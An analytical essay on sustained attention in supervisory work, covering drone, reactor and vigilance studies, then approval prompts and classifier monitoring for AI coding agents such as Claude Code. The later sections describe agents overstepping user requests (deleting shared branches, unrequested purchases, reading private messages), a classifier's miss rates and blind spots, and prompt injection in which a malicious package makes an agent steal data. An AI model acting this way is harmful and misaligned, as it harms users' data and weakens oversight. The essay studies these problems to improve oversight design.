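The idea for the MIT prompts came from an earlier experiment in the same laboratory. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) had 30 people each supervise four simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The vehicles searched an area and tracked the targets they found, largely by themselves. The operator chose where to search, labelled the targets and approved strikes on hostile ones. Participants sat three to a room, each with a separate mission, and could use the internet and phones, read books and eat snacks.

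The software proposed a new schedule for the vehicles every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the participant, and the operator could accept or edit it. Unlike a request to nudge a steering wheel, this required the operator to make a decision about the task itself.

| Interval between requests | Time spent on required work | Over four hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2.41% | 5.8 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 1.69% | 4.1 minutes |
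| 30 minutes | 1.58% | 3.8 minutes |

Hart had designed the intervals to keep people busy for 15%, 10% and 5% of the time, but all three groups were busy for about the same share, 11.4% on average, because they invented work. They revised schedules without being asked and sent vehicles to search extra areas, which shows that people with almost nothing to do will look for something. The most frequent requests added only about two minutes of required work to a four-hour session, so we can learn little from the experiment about what a substantial amount of real work would do.

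The extra work had mixed effects. Busier participants found targets and destroyed hostile ones sooner, but their vehicles tracked targets less well, and they answered the command centre's questions about the mission less accurately. Hart attributes the poorer tracking to participants interrupting the automation. These are correlations, but they suggest that designers shouldn't assume busywork is harmless.

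To measure attention, Hart coded the video of each session into three states:

- **Directed attention** meant that the participant was only watching or using the interface.
- **Divided attention** meant looking at the interface while doing something else, such as eating or talking.
- **Distracted** meant paying no attention to the interface, for example while reading a book or using a phone.

Participants were distracted for an average of 44% of the time, or about an hour and three-quarters, though individuals ranged from 7% to 79%. Directed attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off. People who gave the task more directed attention tended to score better, but the correlation was modest (0.37) and narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.056$).

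*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) appears to describe the same experiment. It reports that reaction times to the system's requests generally decreased over the four hours while directed attention fell. Taken literally, this means that people answered faster as they watched less, perhaps because they had practised. Fast answers were a sign of alertness in Jenkins's light-flash experiment, but here they would have been misleading.

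The idea for the chimes came from the runner-up's behaviour. This participant scored only 1% below the winner despite being distracted far more, apparently by switching attention back to the screen at intervals. Mastracchio and colleagues report that the runner-up was distracted for almost a third of the time, while Mkrtchyan and colleagues give about 45%, compared with 10% for the winner. The higher figure fits better with the 2013 article's statement that four of the five top performers were distracted for more than a third of the time.

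The experiment cannot show that a little distraction improved operators' performance, although MIT News reported that it did. Every participant had distractions available, and the best performer paid the most attention. The second-best performer may also have been lucky, because a score depended on at most four targets, two of them hostile, and a distracted person could happen to look up at the right moments. When Thornburg and colleagues compared people with and without phones and books at a simulated reactor, those without them did better.

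### Chimes that came and went in waves

Mkrtchyan and colleagues tested whether a sound could lead other people to switch attention as the runner-up had. They recruited nine MIT students, aged 18 to 24, for two four-hour sessions on different days with the same simulator. Only one session had chimes, and the order varied between participants. Each student supervised four vehicles and could find six targets, three of them hostile. The required work took 2.1% of the time.

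The students heard the chimes through wireless headphones, so they could move around the room without missing them. The chimes became more and then less frequent in a repeating cycle. The students didn't have to respond, so they had no reset action to learn, and the chimes didn't escalate. The experiment is therefore a fairly pure test of whether a reminder draws people back to a task, but it doesn't test the button presses and penalties that most real systems add.

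Two researchers coded the videos into the same three states that Hart had used.

| | Directed | Divided | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart's 30 participants | 34% | 22% | 44% |
| The nine students, both sessions | 64% | 24% | 12% |
| The least attentive of the nine, with chimes | 40% | 29% | 31% |

The chimes made no significant difference to how the students divided their time between the three states, how much they used the interface or how well they scored. Scores were lower on average with the chimes, but this could easily be chance. Some students were confused at being prompted to pay attention when they had already been working on the interface for some time. These were false prompts, like those that drivers got in Blanco and colleagues' test-track experiments.

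The chimes were meant to change when people looked as well as how much, so an unchanged average does not by itself refute the idea. Mkrtchyan and colleagues checked whether each student's attention rose and fell with the number of chimes. It did so significantly for only one of the nine, the least attentive. He scored above the group's average in the session with chimes and below it in the session without. The researchers conclude that chimes may help people who are often distracted but be unsuitable for those who can concentrate for long periods.

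This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. If the chimes had no effect on anyone, and each of nine independent tests had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - 0.95^9 \approx 37\%$$

Attention also drifts slowly over four hours, which makes a chance match with a slow wave of chimes more likely. The student's score was lower with the chimes than without them, and he looked better only compared with the others, whose scores were also lower with chimes on average. Because the chimes came in his first session, practice could have raised his score in the second and hidden a real benefit, but one person's results aren't enough to tell whether it did.

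The null result for the whole group is also inconclusive. The students were distracted for only about 29 minutes in four hours, so even a perfect prompt could not have improved their attention much. With nine people, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average change is about as large as the variation in that change from person to person, so it would probably have missed a moderate benefit.

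The nine also scored lower than usual on a questionnaire about proneness to boredom, averaging 7.8 against about 10.5 for the US population. It is unclear why they were so much more attentive than Hart's participants, who also knew that cameras were filming them and competed for the same $250 prize. Higher pay may have helped, since they received $400 for two sessions and Hart's participants received $125 for one. The chimes were modeled on the habits of someone who was distracted nearly half the time, but eight of the nine students had little need of such a strategy.

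The students were already less attentive by the second day, with directed attention falling from about 70% of the first session to 58% of the second. Several explained that they knew the system better and no longer needed to watch it so much. An operator on a hundredth shift would presumably be even less attentive. Mkrtchyan and colleagues recommend repeating the test with people who find it hard to concentrate, and finding out whether to time the alerts by the operator's behaviour or the state of the mission. Alerts timed in these ways could avoid interrupting operators who are already busy.

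### Ten minutes of manual control

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tried a stronger intervention, giving the task back to the person. Participants in a flight simulation did tracking and fuel management by hand while monitoring an automated system that handled the engines and sometimes failed. The experiment had three 30-minute sessions.

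One group performed the engine task manually for ten minutes in the middle of the second session before the automation took over again. In a second group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did this. In the comparison groups, the engine task stayed automated throughout.

All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, both of the groups that received it detected significantly more failures while the automation was running. The improvement covered the rest of the experiment, which was another

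$$90 - 40 - 10 = 40\ \text{minutes}$$

This matters more than a quick response to a prompt because the researchers measured the detection of later failures, which engagement prompts are supposed to improve.

The first group's result is more convincing. If researchers pick out people who have just done badly, some will do better afterwards whatever happens to them. That could have inflated the second group's result but not the first's, because everyone in the first group took over the task.

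It is less clear why manual control helped. Running the engines by hand may have reminded people what normal readings look like and how a fault develops, which would restore some of the mental picture that Bainbridge thought operators lose. Alternatively, any ten-minute change of task might have helped. The comparison groups had no other interruption of the same length, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

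Participants also had two other tasks, and they probably missed failures partly because those tasks took up their attention. That is a different problem from the boredom of watching a drone circle a house. Even so, the result suggests that a prompt should make people do the job they will later monitor, as Parasuraman's participants did. The people at Thornburg and colleagues' simulated reactor had to answer questions and copy readings, and still spent much of their time on other things. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of work directly over several hours.

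Ten minutes of manual control in 90 leaves the operator without the automation's help for 11% of the time, and each handover is a chance for error. Manual control would suit a task that a person can still do safely, such as steering on an empty road, better than one that is automated because people cannot do it well enough.

### Tones and short breaks in the laboratory

A sound with no message can make people respond faster for a moment. *Beyond bias* reports an online test in which 18 people pressed a key about 9 milliseconds sooner when an irrelevant tone came with the signal (452 milliseconds instead of 462). A car at 70 miles per hour travels about 30 centimetres in that time. The tone's effect applies to a single response, but a supervising operator needs an effect that lasts until the next hazard.

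The best-known evidence that tones can do more comes from patients with brain injuries. Manly, Hawkins and colleagues (2002), in *Rehabilitation of Executive Function*, gave ten patients 15 minutes to do some of each of five tasks that together would have taken over an hour to finish. The patients often stayed on one task and neglected the rest, and they did significantly worse than uninjured people of similar age and IQ. When brief tones interrupted them as a cue to think about their overall goal, they improved significantly. On important measures they no longer differed significantly from the uninjured group, although ten patients are too few to show that the gap had closed.

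These patients had become too absorbed in one activity, whereas an operator on a quiet watch has too little to hold their attention. The tones might therefore be more useful to people like the pilots of Northwest 188, who were engrossed in a conversation and their laptops, than to someone staring at an uneventful screen. A patient who heard a tone also had an obvious next step, moving on to another task, while an operator who hears a chime and finds nothing wrong can only go on watching.

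Briefly switching tasks is another way to interrupt monotony. In *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused*, Ariga and Lleras (2011) asked people to watch for targets while remembering some digits. According to The American Scholar, the targets were among lines that appeared on a screen about twice a second. People who recalled the digits only at the end got steeply worse at spotting targets. Those who also had to recall them during the task (in two brief breaks, according to the University of Illinois) showed no decline.

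Their explanation is goal habituation. A person who keeps the same goal in mind for a long time gradually stops acting on it, and briefly dropping the goal and then resuming it restores its effect. If this is right, even a prompt with no information about the plant or the road could help, as long as it briefly takes the operator off the task.

A much larger experiment did not find the benefit. Helton and Russell (2012), in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, gave 498 people a visual vigilance task with brief task switches, meaningless cues or neither. All the groups became slower and worse at telling targets from non-targets, to the same degree, and reported similar amounts of unrelated thinking. A Bayesian analysis, which can measure support for the absence of an effect, found substantial support for it. Helton and Russell think watching uses up mental resources,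 which neither a tone nor another task can replenish.

Later evidence gives more support to breaks, but not to the idea that they reduce mind-wandering. In *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering*, Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki had 45 students press a key for every digit that flashed up except 3. Halfway through, some watched a three-minute film of landscapes, some did a different mental task and the rest carried on. Accuracy fell significantly only for those who carried on. The students who switched tasks had a significant advantage over that group ($p = 0.042$), but those who watched the film did not ($p = 0.10$). With 13 to 17 students in each group, the difference between the film and the new task could easily be due to chance.

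Chen and colleagues also interrupted everyone about every 40 seconds to ask whether they had been focused on the task. These questions were much like engagement prompts, yet reports of mind-wandering still rose over time in all three groups. Because every group was asked the questions, we can't tell whether they slowed the rise, but students could clearly answer one every 40 seconds and drift off in between. The breaks improved accuracy only in the periods when students said they had been on task, so they did little to help during the lapses that worry designers most.

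Breaks may be worth having for other reasons. *Give me a break!*, a meta-analysis of breaks shorter than ten minutes, found that they reduced fatigue and kept people feeling energetic. They improved performance at clerical and creative work but not at mentally demanding tasks, and longer breaks helped performance more. Unlike a chime, a proper break also requires somebody else to take over the operator's watch.

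### Minutes at a screen and hours on watch

Most of this laboratory work tested people for minutes on a simple task. Chen's students worked for about half an hour, and Manly's patients did more varied tasks for 15 minutes. Parasuraman's flight simulation lasted an hour and a half. Only the two MIT experiments studied hours of supervision, and four hours is only a third of a long drone shift. The strongest evidence against uninformative cues, from Helton and Russell, comes from a simple visual task. Locomotive alerters have prompted engineers for decades, but that record has no comparison group.

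Researchers disagree about how far results from simple tasks apply to real supervision. Wohleber (2019) describes two views in *Vigilance and Automation*. Hancock attributes the vigilance decrement to typical laboratory displays, which bore people and deprive them of control in ways that a real workplace may not. Warm and colleagues argue that automation makes the decrement more likely because it turns operators into watchers, however good the display is. A study by Gunn, Warm and others did find a decrement in a task with unmanned aircraft.

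The MIT results partly support both sides. Participants' directed attention fell over the hours, as Warm would expect, but they also redrew search areas, checked their email or read, which Mackworth's volunteers were not free to do. A tone in a simple vigilance task is meant to revive someone who is probably still facing the screen. An operator in a control room may be reading a book when the tone sounds, and has good reason to go back to it after looking up and finding nothing happening.

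## Approval prompts for AI coding agents

An AI coding agent interrupts its user with decisions that matter, unlike the chimes in the MIT experiment, which gave people nothing to decide. The agent is a language model that writes software and acts on the user's computer by editing files, running commands and fetching material from the internet. It waits for permission before many of these actions, so a developer may answer dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day. In a 2026 study by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, about six in seven people approved a clearly dangerous command.

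### What the user has to judge

In Claude Code's manual mode, a typical prompt shows a short description such as "Run the test suite", the exact command, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can approve, refuse, or approve and turn off prompts for similar commands. According to Anthropic, that last choice usually carries over to later sessions on the same project. Most commands that only read information run without a prompt.

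An approval prompt, unlike an engagement prompt, requires a judgement about one particular action, and the answer determines whether that action happens. Train drivers who cancelled warnings out of habit could still brake for the signal, but a developer who presses "yes" out of habit has already authorised the command. Not responding is safer here than in a car, though, because the agent waits for an answer.

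Approval prompts also differ from condition alarms because Claude Code asks for approval based on the type of action, whether or not anything suggests danger. If 1 in 1,000 prompts is for a dangerous command, the one the user should refuse looks much like the rest.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93% of prompts, according to the article, and by August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%. But a high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe and useful. To measure attention, researchers have to find out how people respond to requests they should refuse.

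### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such a test. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether to block an action.

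The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier alone stopped 800, and the person alone stopped 6. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone, because the testers refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

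The gap between 800 and 6 is far too large to be chance, but it is less clear how well it represents developers at work. The testers were in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. They may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do damage. Real users also have an advantage over any classifier because they know what they want the agent to do, and the testers had less of that advantage. The article doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, so readers can't tell whether the 143 refusals reflect careful reading or occasional caution.

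Testers caught a dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue building up, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study compares people who saw it early with different people who saw it late. That comparison would be fair if Anthropic chose the command's position at random and testers were equally likely to get that far. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the position or how many people were in each group. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who approved them fastest from the start.

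Even near the beginning of a session, 83% of testers approved the command. If detection really does decline during a session, an agent that prompted rarely enough to keep its user fresh would still raise detection to only about 17%, so most of the failure must have another cause. The testers may have arrived with a habit of approving, as the railroad engineers in the alerter simulator probably did, or they may not have understood the commands.

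Anthropic published these results in an article explaining its decision to make the classifier the default on several of its plans, which it did a week later. The company had an interest in showing that manual review works badly, and it did not publish the dangerous commands with the article.

Its evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users choose the mode. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of its customers, an engineer at the software company Gusto describes switching to manual checks when a session touches live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious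 harm, however carefully their users read the prompts.

### Whole plans and single commands

Claude Code can also present a written plan for a whole task before it edits anything. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single requests. Anthropic interprets the gap as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. They probably do, but several other factors would produce the same gap.

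Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists "No, keep planning" as the way to refuse a coding agent's plan, after which the user tells the agent what to change. Many rejections of plans are therefore requests for a revision. Users may also ask for plans mainly when a task is difficult or when they have strong opinions about it.

A plan also contains more to object to. Suppose that users scrutinise every step of a plan exactly as closely as they do a single command, and object to each with a probability of 3%. If the objections are independent, the chance of at least one in a plan of 16 steps is

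$$1 - 0.97^{16} \approx 39\%$$

so the gap could arise without any difference in attention. Real plans vary in length and their steps are not independent, but the calculation shows how little the two percentages prove.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, shows a similar contrast. Users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, but corrected it after about 46% of prompts. People evidently often have corrections to make once they see the direction or result of an agent's work.

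Developers may intervene mostly for reasons that have little to do with danger. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they intervened. 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A sensible plan can also lead to a harmful command. In one incident on which Anthropic based its classifier's rules, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and it tried to delete the copies on a shared server. A user who had approved that cleanup as a step in a plan would not have expected the agent to do this.

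*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, finds that abstract plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while most approval prompts in current products show only a one-line raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt was uninformative because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

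Even when a command is well explained, a user may be unable to judge it in isolation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information the user needs may lie outside the action, for instance in what the agent did earlier. Reading a confidential file and uploading a report are both ordinary requests, but together they can leak confidential information.

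### What developers do with the prompts

Developers describe their habits more favourably than Anthropic's test suggests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is an underestimate. One interviewee complained that reading everything defeats the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

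The developers also said they were selective in their attention. Roughly three-quarters said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. The nurses were similarly selective, responding fastest to the alarms that mattered. If developers are this selective in practice, they may catch more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, but Salerno and colleagues relied on what developers reported and did not observe them. Participants also said they were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, which supports the suspicion that the testers were less careful than people working on their own projects.

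Wu and colleagues found that developers who review an agent's code carefully are not necessarily careful when approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. It doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, since developers who take more risks may run into more incidents.

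Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in the code, were less likely to approve without careful review four types of action, including access to secrets and destructive commands. These developers may simply be more careful, but a diff also gives them something concrete to look at.

Many users have stopped most of the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. About half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules to allow certain commands, and many of these rules permitted almost anything. For instance, a rule that allows every Python command allows any Python program to run. Ships' officers switched off their watch alarms in much the same way, though developers are using an option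 the product offers.

Developers can turn off approval prompts and still supervise the agent. New users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users grant it more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that some of them watch it work and step in when they see a problem. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also set limits beforehand, planned with the agent and reviewed its work afterwards.

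### Screening the routine actions

Anthropic's replacement for the prompts, auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and later versions extended it to every plan. It works in steps:

- Read-only actions and edits to files within the project mostly go ahead without review.
- The classifier examines most other actions, such as shell commands and use of the internet. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision.
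- If the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns why and usually tries a safer way.
- After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again.

Sending each block to the agent first saves the user from a large number of false alarms. In the company's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, the share of blocks that are justified is

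$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.83}{0.001 \times 0.83 + 0.999 \times 0.004} \approx 17\%$$

A user who had to review every block would still find about five in six unnecessary. In auto mode, the agent can usually respond to an unnecessary block by trying again, without involving the user.

The 17% miss rate comes from too few examples to be precise. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. An attentive person who remembers what they asked for could correct this kind of mistake.

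OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox that restricts the files and network connections it can use. Users previously had to approve or deny its requests to cross that boundary, but a separate agent now does this (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). The sandbox's restrictions stay the same, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

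### Whether rarer prompts get better answers

A car's alerts get stronger when the driver has not responded, whereas Claude Code's auto mode prompts the person when a classifier has repeatedly blocked the agent's actions. These prompts are rare and follow real signs of trouble, which should make people take them more seriously.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a theoretical case for requesting approval less often. In its model, every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so a system that refers more actions to a person can be less safe than one that refers fewer. The result depends on how quickly people are assumed to tire, and the study included no human reviewers.

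An experiment with real people found little sign of better answers to prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, appointments and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve or refuse each action. In another, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and prompted people about the other ten. A third group first wrote rules for whether to allow, forbid or ask about each of four kinds of action.

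| | Prompt for every action | Model screened first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Screening raised the share of prompts that people should have refused from 39% (7 of 18) to 70% (7 of 10). People refused slightly less often with screening, though chance could explain the difference. If they had been discounting the prompts because most were harmless, screening should have made them refuse more often.

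People who wrote their own rules did worst because they rarely used the rules to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. All three groups still reported feeling highly in control.

Yan's experiment involved no real money or data, and participants may have welcomed some of the extra actions, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group allowed. Prompts were also frequent, and even the screened group got ten in a session of about 11 minutes. It is still unknown how well a developer would judge a single prompt after hours without one.

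A real failure may bring attention back for a while. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code had a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks, and in two others the checks failed visibly. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). When they missed one, they still usually rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

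Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This suggests a single success was enough to undo the failure's effect on attention. The evidence is thin, because those 11 tasks came from six people and some defects were much harder to find than others. Overall, participants did no better on hidden defects after a visible failure than before one. If the short-lived effect is real, it favours auto mode's fallback, which prompts the user immediately after a series of blocks.

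However, Vorwerck writes that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. That user may therefore have to work out what the agent has been doing before answering. Bainbridge's process operators had the same problem when they had to step back in after an alarm. Approving the blocked action also restores auto mode, which again makes approval the convenient answer.

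### Limiting what the agent can reach

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He is more worried about prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file that it reads. Anthropic had commissioned an outside firm to test this, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode.

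Willison wants more independent confirmation. He describes a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files before running the tests. The download looks like an ordinary step but steals the user's data, and he doesn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent it. A person reading the same command would probably approve it too. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm if somebody misled the agents. After the Milford Haven explosion, the regulator similarly advised that safety should not depend on somebody's response.

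Anthropic still recommends that users of auto mode review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though it found that people miss most dangerous commands. People who choose to check a few important actions on systems they are responsible for are probably more attentive than paid testers clicking through routine requests, but no study has measured the difference.

Restricting an agent's access also has drawbacks. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because users must configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Without access to the live database, an agent can neither delete it nor repair it. Developers who need the repair must grant access, and then a person or an automated system must again decide which commands to allow.
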